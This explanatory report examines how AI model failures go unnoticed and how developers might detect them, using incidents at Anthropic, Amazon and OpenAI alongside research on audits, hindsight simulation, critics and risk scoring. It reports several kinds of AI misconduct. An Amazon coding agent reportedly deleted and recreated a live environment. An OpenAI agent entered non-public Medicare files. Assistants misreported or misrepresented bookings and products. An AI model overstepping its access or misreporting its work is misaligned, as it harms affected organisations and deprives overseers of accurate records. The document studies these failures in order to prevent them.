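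Anthropic's tests also missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules slowed the investigation by limiting engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users hadn't reported. Anthropic has good reason to protect private conversations, but as a result, engineers looking for unreported failures mostly see reported ones. Complaints jumped on 29 August, the day of the routine change, but nobody immediately connected the two.

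The compiler bug's history goes back further, to December 2024, when Anthropic's engineers found that the most probable word sometimes disappeared and added a workaround. In August 2025, they fixed what they believed was the root cause and removed the workaround, which had been hiding a deeper bug. That bug could appear or disappear depending on whether debugging tools were on, and the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic's public incident log, added Opus 3 to the affected models on 12 September, after user reports led the company to notice the problem there. Anthropic never reproduced the bug on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change for that model too as a precaution.

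Anthropic said it had developed tests that better distinguish working systems from broken ones, and would run quality tests continuously on the systems customers use. But a similar confusion arose in spring 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of complaints to three product changes.

- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default level of reasoning to reduce delays. It restored the higher level on 7 April, after users said they preferred better answers.
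- On 26 March, it released a change that was supposed to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. A bug cleared it again on every later turn, so Claude seemed forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
- On 16 April, it added an instruction to keep answers short, which reduced the quality of the code. It removed the instruction on 20 April.

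The three changes affected different users at different times, and together they looked like a single broad, inconsistent decline. Anthropic believes a second effect of the bug in idle sessions led some users to report that they were reaching their usage limits too quickly, which seemed to be an unrelated problem.

Human and automated code reviews, several kinds of test, and use by Anthropic's own staff had all failed to catch the bug. Two unrelated internal experiments made it harder to reproduce, and engineers needed over a week to find and confirm the cause. The instruction to write less had passed several weeks of testing. One test did show a 3% drop, but it was part of a broader set that was not run until the investigation.

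Anthropic credits users who sent detailed reports or posted reproducible examples with making the fixes possible. This supports collecting complaints, since they revealed faults that the tests had missed. But the complaints were useful because engineers investigated them. A training loop that penalised the model for each complaint would have adjusted its weights in response to problems in the surrounding product.

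### The dispute over Amazon's coding agent

Anthropic was eventually able to settle on one account of the causes, but Amazon and some of its employees gave different accounts of what an AI tool had done in an outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business. Four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that the interruption occurred in mid-December 2025, after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, change a system that customers use to track their spending (Rosner-Uddin, 2026, *An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services*).

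Amazon confirmed that the service had failed but rejected the explanation. It attributed the interruption to user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and argued that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem.

| Question | People cited by Rosner-Uddin | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| How serious was it? | It lasted 13 hours | It was brief and affected one service in one of 39 regions |
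| What part did Kiro play? | It decided to "delete and recreate the environment" | The involvement of AI was a coincidence |
| Why could it happen? | Engineers let the agent act without intervention or a second person's approval | An engineer had broader permissions than expected |
| Was there another such outage? | Yes, AI tools were involved in at least two | There was another incident, but it was outside AWS and also a user error |

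Amazon first told the Financial Times that a second incident hadn't affected a "customer facing AWS service", then called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". After GeekWire reported the denial, a spokesperson explained that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

Neither account comes from a neutral party. Amazon sells Kiro to other companies, and the employees spoke anonymously. But their main claims about the December outage are compatible. Kiro may have chosen a destructive action, and tighter permissions or a second reviewer might have stopped it. Amazon's argument that a person could have made the same mistake supports better access controls, but it doesn't show that the agent's choice was sound. Amazon says it introduced such controls along with mandatory peer review.

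Whether the outage is recorded as user error or AI error can affect later training. A record of "user error" gives no reason to make Kiro less likely to delete a working system, while a record of "AI error" may leave the permissions unchanged. The choice also affects counts of AI incidents. OECD's *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026), an automatically written entry in an incident monitor, treats the agent's actions as central and counts the outage as an AI incident, whereas Amazon's explanation would exclude it.

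Amazon also said it had received no customer inquiries about the interruption. If that is right, a feedback loop that relied on customer complaints would have missed it, even though the service had stopped working and Amazon's engineers knew.

A second dispute, in March 2026, concerned a series of failures on Amazon's retail website. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that four severe incidents happened in one week, including one that kept shoppers from checking out for six hours. According to the Financial Times, an internal document prepared for a meeting about the failures first named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents, but the reference was deleted before the meeting. Fortune (2026) adds that CNBC had also seen the documents and reported the deletion.

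Amazon replied that only one of the incidents had involved an AI tool and none had involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon described the cause as unrelated to AI, saying its systems had let an engineer's error spread further than it should have.

The deletion could have been a correction of an early guess or an attempt to protect the company's AI tools, and the public evidence doesn't show which. Either way, anyone who used the final document as a training label would learn nothing about the role of AI, while anyone who used the earlier draft would blame AI for several incidents. Even on Amazon's account, the one incident that involved AI had at least four contributing causes: the outdated wiki page, the tool that relied on it, the engineer who followed the tool's advice and the system that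 let the error spread. Updating the wiki would prevent that mistake, and teaching the tool to check the age of its sources could prevent others.

### Months before anyone noticed

An AI agent's failure can stay hidden for months even when it affects an outside organisation with security staff. In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending gained access to non-public files on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents released to the Australian parliament to reconstruct what followed.

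| Date in Australia, 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security team sees the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness in the portal | 88 |
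| 24 September | The Australian government announces the breach | 97 |

The AI Incident Database dates the breach to 18 June, presumably because of the time difference with the United States. OpenAI found it by reviewing records of billions of evaluation and training runs. No complaint or alarm from Australia prompted the discovery, although the agency's security centre operates around the clock. Jose and Thomas (2026), in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*, report that the government's investigation would also examine why its own systems hadn't detected the agent.

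The government said the portal held aggregate statistics and no individual medical histories, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. The breach may have stayed hidden partly because no patient had a reason to complain. The agent was also looking for information it needed for its task. If a training system had scored the run only on whether the final answer was correct, a successful search could have scored well however the agent got the data. The published timeline doesn't show whether this was a training run or what score it received.

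Of the 83 days before OpenAI contacted the agency, 29 came after OpenAI's security team had documented the breach. The company sent its email to an inbox for tips from the public, where nobody read it for about 36 hours. A developer can know about a failure for weeks before the affected organisation does, and the organisation may have evidence of the consequences that the developer lacks.

Jose and Thomas report that the Medicare breach was one of several incidents involving OpenAI's agents that the company disclosed well after they happened. They add that Anthropic, Google and Meta have also disclosed cases in which their agents accessed outside systems.

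## Attempts to make silent failures visible

Some researchers expect learning from real use to supply what benchmarks and human text lack, while others expect it to repeat the errors that users miss. The best-known optimistic case is *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025), which argues that the strongest models will soon have little left to learn from human data and will have to learn from the consequences of their own actions.

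Silver and Sutton mainly object to prejudgement, which means rating an output before anyone has acted on it, as when an expert rates a cake recipe by reading it. They call a reward "grounded" if it measures the consequences of acting on the output, such as how the cake tastes to someone who eats it. An agent that learns from prejudgement can't discover methods its raters undervalue, whereas grounded measurements such as costs, error rates and exam results don't depend on anyone's foresight. Silver and Sutton suggest combining such measurements to fit each user's goal, and using occasional feedback from the user to correct the combination.

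Training a coding assistant on error rates and server bills would improve on rewarding it whenever a programmer presses Tab to accept a suggestion. A slow query eventually raises both, even if nobody complains to the assistant.

The pessimists can point to Kongsilp's simulated customers, who thanked the assistant for bookings it hadn't changed. Silver and Sutton could reply that the grounded signal in that case was the booking database, not the customer's thanks. But their safeguard against a badly chosen reward is the user's dissatisfaction, so the reward won't be corrected if nobody notices the harm. They concede there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment". In the discussion of a critical reply, *The era of experience has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, even the critic expects AI companies to train out flagrant lying and cheating because feedback on both is readily available,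 but that argument doesn't apply to failures that leave no feedback.

The disagreement is partly about whether a failure affects a developer's records soon enough, and in a way the developer can trace to the model's action. The slow query does affect those records, at least in a busy shop. The payment field lowers recorded sales, but by too little for anyone to notice. The misplaced module boundary makes work take longer a year later, but nobody knows how many hours the other layout would have taken.

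Statistical reweighting, or a judge that waits for a clear verdict, can make better use of users' reactions. The remedies below are meant to obtain information that no user has given.

### Random audits

An audit sample is a set of outputs that a developer chooses at random and checks thoroughly, whether or not anyone has complained. Suppose an assistant makes 10,000 code changes in a month, and 3% of them contain a fault that nobody has noticed. If the auditors miss nothing, checking 500 changes will reveal about 15 faults. The 95% margin of error is

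1.96 × √(0.03 × 0.97 / 500) ≈ 0.015

or about 1.5 percentage points either way. Halving the margin takes about four times as many checks.

If the audit finds no faults, the true rate could still be above zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of finding none is (1 − p)⁵⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.6%. Finding no faults therefore suggests a rate below about 0.6%, which still allows up to 60 faulty changes in the month. The audit would probably miss a fault that occurs once in 10,000 changes, because the sample has only a 5% chance of including one. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 30,000 checks. This makes random audits a poor way to detect rare disasters, such as a change that deletes a customer's data.

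They are also expensive. At an hour per change, 500 checks would occupy about three people full time for the month.

Developers can find more silent faults with the same number of checks by checking risky changes more often. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that scores the risk of each code change. In its example, flagging 10% of changes catches 60% of those that cause incidents. If silent faults were concentrated in the same way, 250 checks among the 1,000 riskiest changes would find 45 of them, and 250 checks among the other 9,000 would find about three. The total would be 48 faults, compared with 15 from 500 random checks. The estimate of the overall rate would be about as precise as with random checks, provided the developer weights each group by its share of all changes. But the score is based on incidents that people noticed,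 and silent faults may occur in changes it rates as low-risk. Developers need to check some of those changes to find out.

Auditors also make mistakes. If they catch 60% of the faults and wrongly flag 2% of the sound changes, they will flag about 19 of the 500 changes. The estimated fault rate is then 3.7%, which is fairly close to the true rate only because the missed faults and the false flags nearly cancel out. About half of the flagged changes would be sound, so training on them would penalise good code.

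An audit finds failures that a careful person could see, including those that users noticed but didn't report. It misses failures that haven't happened yet, though checking the same 500 changes again a year later would find some of them, if the developer can wait that long.

### Judging an answer after its consequences

Simulating an outcome can sometimes replace waiting for it. *RLHS* describes an experiment in which a chatbot helps customers choose between three products. The chatbot can see every feature of each product, while the customer has to ask. Under ordinary training, a simulated customer rates the conversation as soon as it ends. Under hindsight simulation, the customer first decides whether to buy, then learns from a model whether the purchase met their requirement, and then rates the conversation.

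The researchers trained chatbots on 10,000 comparisons, with Llama-3.1-70B playing the customer and simulating the outcomes. They scored the true utility of each decision: 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product without the required feature. A suitable purchase scored the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so the best possible score was 1. Training with immediate ratings raised satisfaction but pushed true utility below zero, while training with hindsight raised both.

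They then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B on 200 people recruited online, half of whom used each version.

| Average result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the decision (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on buyers' choices to return the product | 0.64 | 0.23 |

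A company that collected only immediate ratings would have seen almost no difference between the two chatbots. This is good evidence that delaying judgement can reveal failures that users don't notice at first, even when the delay is simulated. The benefit also extended beyond shopping. On a set of tests for hallucination, where higher scores are better, the original model averaged 0.44, the version trained on immediate ratings 0.43 and the hindsight version 0.50.

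Hindsight simulation works partly because the chatbot can't influence the simulated outcome by what it tells the customer. If the chatbot claims a television has 8K resolution, the customer may believe it, but the simulator still reveals the real resolution. However, the simulator can be wrong, and its mistakes would mislead training. In this experiment, the simulator only had to reveal facts from a table. To judge the shop's module boundary, it would have to predict what the owners will want next year. The researchers acknowledge that long processes with several stages will need more elaborate simulations.

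### Rewarding code that survives

Other researchers wait for a real outcome. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, use records from the coding platform OpenHands. (They are a different group from the Wang, Chen and colleagues behind *OpenClaw-RL*.) They divide conversations into segments, each running from a user's request to the point where the agent finishes. The survival of a segment is

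lines from the segment that remain in the final accepted change / all lines the segment contributed

If a person rewrites half of the agent's lines before accepting the change, survival is 0.5. This measure scores each segment separately, whereas a record that the whole change was accepted gives every contributing segment the same score.

Only 4% of about 152,000 segments had a survival score, mostly because the researchers couldn't link the rest to saved code. To use the others, they had OpenAI's o3 label every segment for 24 features, such as insufficient testing, a frustrated user or a network failure. They then trained a small critic model with 4 billion parameters to predict both the features and survival.

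The results support part of Silver and Sutton's case. Critics trained only on benchmark tasks did no better than chance at predicting real outcomes. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.45 for survival and 0.48 for acceptance, while the best critic trained on real use scored 0.69 for survival. Critics trained with two other ways of converting survival into a training target scored only 0.51 and 0.54, so the advantage depends heavily on how that conversion is done.

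The team also trained a 30-billion-parameter coding model on different selections of segments. Before this training, the model solved 46.6% of 500 benchmark tasks. It solved 46.2% after training on random segments, 47.8% after training on segments chosen by the critic, and 50.4% after training on segments whose code had survived completely. The last gain is 19 tasks, and part of it could be due to chance.

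Measuring whether code survives reveals failures that people fix without telling the developer. But the measurement stops when the project accepts the change, so it misses everything that goes wrong later. Measuring for longer would help with faults that people can easily remove, but it could make matters worse for architectural debt, because code that 18 other parts depend on tends to survive even if everyone regrets it.

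### The price of waiting

Late outcomes are harder to train on. Cursor can produce a new version of its model every five hours. A company that worked at this pace and waited 90 days for each outcome would be scoring outputs from a model 432 versions old. The current model may no longer make the same mistakes, or may make new ones that don't appear in the old outputs.

A standard correction weights each old output by its probability under the new model divided by its probability under the old one. This works badly for long outputs. If the new model is 1% less likely to produce each of 1,000 tokens, the weight is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 23,000, and the output has almost no effect on training. If the new model is 1% more likely to produce each token, the weight is about 21,000.

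A more practical approach is to train a critic on the late outcomes and use it to score new outputs immediately, as Wang and colleagues do with survival. The critic can flag a bad design on the first day only if similar designs caused trouble before and left warning signs in the code or conversation. The developer also has to retrain the critic as models change and, with permission, store old outputs linked to their outcomes.

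### Tests that bring the failure forward

Developers can create the conditions in which a fault would appear. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey of reinforcement learning for code, recommends running generated programs and basing rewards on the results whenever a reliable check is available. The test conditions matter because a program that passes on 1,000 rows today may still fail on 10 million next year.

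| Test | What the test does | Failure it could recover | What the designer must already know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated load | Increases the data, traffic or number of machines | The slow query | What will grow, and roughly how far |
| Injected fault | Stops a machine or makes a service fail to answer | A call without a time limit | What can break, and how the program should respond |
| Altered API | Renames a field or changes its unit | The payment field | What kinds of change providers make |
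| Repeated extension | Asks for new features after the first version is complete | The module boundary | What owners are likely to request |

For simulated load, the reward can depend on how quickly the running time grows. If a program takes time t₁ on n₁ rows and t₂ on n₂ rows, its growth exponent is

log(t₂ / t₁) / log(n₂ / n₁)

If running time grows as a power of table size, the exponent is about 1 for a query that reads the whole table, about 2 for code that compares every pair of customers, and close to zero for a query that uses an index. A training environment could subtract points for an exponent above some limit without building a table of 10 million rows. The designer still has to know that the table will grow, because indexing a table that stays small is wasted effort.

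If every test alters an API in a harmful way, a model that always raises an alarm will get full marks. The environment should therefore include runs in which nothing changes, and penalise false alarms in them. It should also keep some kinds of change out of training, to test whether the model has learned a general precaution or only memorised the changes it was trained on.

Repeated extension is the most direct test for architectural debt, but it takes a lot of computation. Suppose the model proposes eight layouts for the shop, and an agent then attempts each of three later requests four times on every layout, starting afresh each time. Finding out which layout was easiest to extend takes 96 further runs. Pan and colleagues' experiment shows why the later requests, the agent and the tests should be the same for every layout, since otherwise an easy request could make a bad layout look good.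 If the later requests are unrealistic, the model may learn to prepare for changes that nobody wants.

SlopCodeBench and Pan et al. use extension tasks to measure models. There is little published evidence on whether training models on such tasks makes their code easier to maintain years later.

The larger problem is that if designers copy faults from incident reports, their tests will have the same gaps as the reports. The catalogue in *FailureAtlas*, for example, contained only two silent failures. Designers can use tests to apply what was learned from an already understood failure more widely, but tests are much less likely to reveal a kind of failure that nobody has thought of.

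### Model reviewers

A second model could be used to look for failures that users missed, since it costs far less than having a person check outputs. In 2026, Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested a closely related ability by asking whether a model judge can recognise an improvement that a model could only have made in response to a complaint.

The researchers took strong answers to 500 hard questions about subjects such as software and mathematics, and had Gemini 3 Flash plant four kinds of small error in them, one at a time. An error of omission might turn a database command that deletes inactive users into one that deletes all users. Gemini 3 Flash and the smaller Qwen3-8B then each revised every faulty answer twice, once with a simulated complaint that explained how to fix it and once without. They repeated the comparison on 1,000 real conversations that contained users' complaints.

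| Faulty answers | Model revising them | Fixed without the complaint | Fixed with the complaint | Judge chose the fixed answer when only the complaint had produced a fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3% | 95.6% | 54.6% |
| Planted errors | Qwen3-8B | 42.7% | 77.9% | 80.9% |
| Real conversations | Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% | 34% |
| Real conversations | Qwen3-8B | 26% | 53% | 54% |

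The judge in the last column was Gemini 3.1 Pro, which saw both revisions but not the complaint, and could declare a tie. It did well on planted errors that the much weaker Qwen model had failed on, but badly on those that the closely related Gemini 3 Flash had failed on. This suggests that similar models miss some of the same errors. If so, a reviewer about as capable as the model it checks will tend to miss the failures that the model can't find in its own work.

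The results for real conversations are less certain. The researchers used a model, which could read the complaint, to judge which revisions had fixed the problem. Its judgments agreed well with a human check on planted errors (0.81, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), but much less well on real conversations (0.24).

When the judge compared an answer containing a planted error with the original, which differed only in that error, it chose the original at least 96.6% of the time for every kind of error. It did worse when comparing two complete rewrites, where differences in style could affect its choice. A reviewer of new code usually has no error-free copy to compare it with. On this evidence, model reviewers are more reliable at checking whether a developer has fixed a reported fault than at finding faults that nobody has reported.

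Reviewers can still be useful. *Steer, Don't Solve* (2026) reports that small critics, trained to comment on an agent's work in progress, raised the share of benchmark tasks that six coding agents solved by between 5.6% and 16.0%. On tasks where some of eight attempts had succeeded and others had failed, Wang and colleagues' critic picked a successful attempt 73.8% of the time, compared with 57.9% for a random choice. It took about a second per segment, while o3 took 17 seconds to label one. In both studies, success meant passing the benchmark's tests, so the critics found failures that existing tests could already reveal.

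There is less evidence that model reviewers catch production defects that people miss. At Meta, experts examined the incidents that followed automated review. A short footnote by Adams and colleagues most likely means that these experts judged that human reviewers wouldn't have caught any of the incidents. This shows that human reviewers would miss some faults, but the automated reviewer had missed the same ones. A better test would have people and models review the same changes, then compare their objections with what went wrong over the following year.

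### Turning review comments into rules

Human reviewers already find faults that are recorded only in the company's review system. *Self-Improving AI Coding Agents Through Accumulated Behavioral Rules* (July 2026) describes a way for a company to pass what reviewers find to its own agents. When an engineer accepts a reviewer's comment and thinks the mistake could recur, the team adds a rule to a file that every agent loads at the start of a session. In one case, an agent had connected to an internal service without adding the connection to a security list, so the new rule required an entry for every such connection.

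The team used the system on a platform of more than 35 services. Over four weeks, the file grew from 5 to 18 general rules, along with coding standards and a checklist. The researchers tracked nine kinds of mistake and saw none recur in 74 "exposures", which seem to be sessions after the team had added the relevant rule. If each exposure had been an independent opportunity to make the mistake, the result would be consistent with a recurrence rate of up to about 4%, but some of the sessions may not have offered an opportunity.

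The study had no control group and drew all 11 recorded sessions from one organisation, so it can't show how many mistakes the rules prevented. The whole file had only about 4,800 words and took up less than 5% of the space available to a model that can read 128,000 tokens at once. But rules can conflict. One required agents always to close a certain kind of resource after use, while another forbade closing some of them, and a person had to narrow the first.

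The system changes the agent's instructions, not its weights, although a developer could also use the rules to write training examples. Either way, a fault that reviewers miss never becomes a rule. If a reviewer's comment is mistaken, every agent follows the mistaken rule that results. Reviewers may also write fewer comments over time, as happened at the company that He and colleagues studied.

### Linking production data to a change

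Monitoring a running program can reveal faults that reviewers missed, but a developer can learn from them only after finding the change that caused them. Companies often release a new version to a few machines first, called a canary release, so that they can compare those machines with the rest. Suppose the canary machines handle 10,000 requests, of which 0.1% normally fail. A change that triples the failure rate will produce about 30 errors instead of 10, while the rate on the other machines stays the same. Traffic and outside services affect both groups, so the change very likely caused the extra errors.

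| Signal | How well it identifies the change |
|---|---|
| Errors rise only on the canary machines | Very well, if they received only one change |
| A crash report names a line of code | Well, although an earlier line may have caused the crash |
| Errors rise everywhere soon after a release | Moderately, because other changes may have gone out at the same time |
| A page slows down over several months | Poorly, because no release coincides with the problem |
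| An outside service changes the meaning of a field | Hardly at all, because old and new versions fail together |
| New features take longer to build each year | Hardly at all, because many old decisions contribute |

A canary release would miss all three invented faults from the shop, since none of them does any harm at release. Engineers are more likely to trace the slow query if they label each query with the change that introduced it and record its running time as the table grows.

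Several companies use past incidents to predict which new changes are risky. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (2024) describes an early version of Meta's risk score, trained on changes that had caused severe faults. Holding back 10% of changes at random would catch about 10% of such faults, so a useful score must catch many more. Kurup's *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026) reports that a similar approach at Amazon Prime Video caught an average of 83% of risky changes across two datasets. Code complexity predicted risk better than the number of lines changed.

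Models that score the risk of code changes learn only from failures that somebody traced. *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (2026), from a large unnamed technology company, covers only outages that engineers could attribute to a particular change. That is sensible for studying causes, but a risk model trained to count every other change as safe will learn to rate changes that caused silent failures as safe too.

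The consequences are greater when the score decides which changes people review. Meta's RADAR system combines the risk score with fixed rules and a model reviewer. It approves a change automatically only if the model's confidence that the change is safe is at least 8 out of 10, and any sign of a bug or security risk sends the change to a person. For some AI-written changes, RADAR also checks the record of the standing instructions that produced them. Those instructions qualify for automatic approval only if they caused no production incidents in the previous 60 days and led to few reverts. This is a practical way to reward code for causing no trouble, but most architectural debt takes longer than 60 days to become visible.

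Adams and colleagues report that RADAR had reviewed more than 535,000 changes. Those changes caused incidents at one-fiftieth the rate of other changes, and engineers reverted them at one-third the rate. Much of the difference probably comes from selection. If the riskiest 10% of changes cause 60% of incidents, the other 90% cause incidents at less than one-thirteenth the rate of the riskiest 10%, even before anyone reviews them. The researchers accept that their comparison doesn't show that RADAR caused the low rates.

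A type of change that tends to fail silently may be approved automatically because it has a clean record, and people then look at it even less. Meta could test for this by sending a random share of the automatically approved changes to human reviewers and tracking those changes for longer than 60 days.
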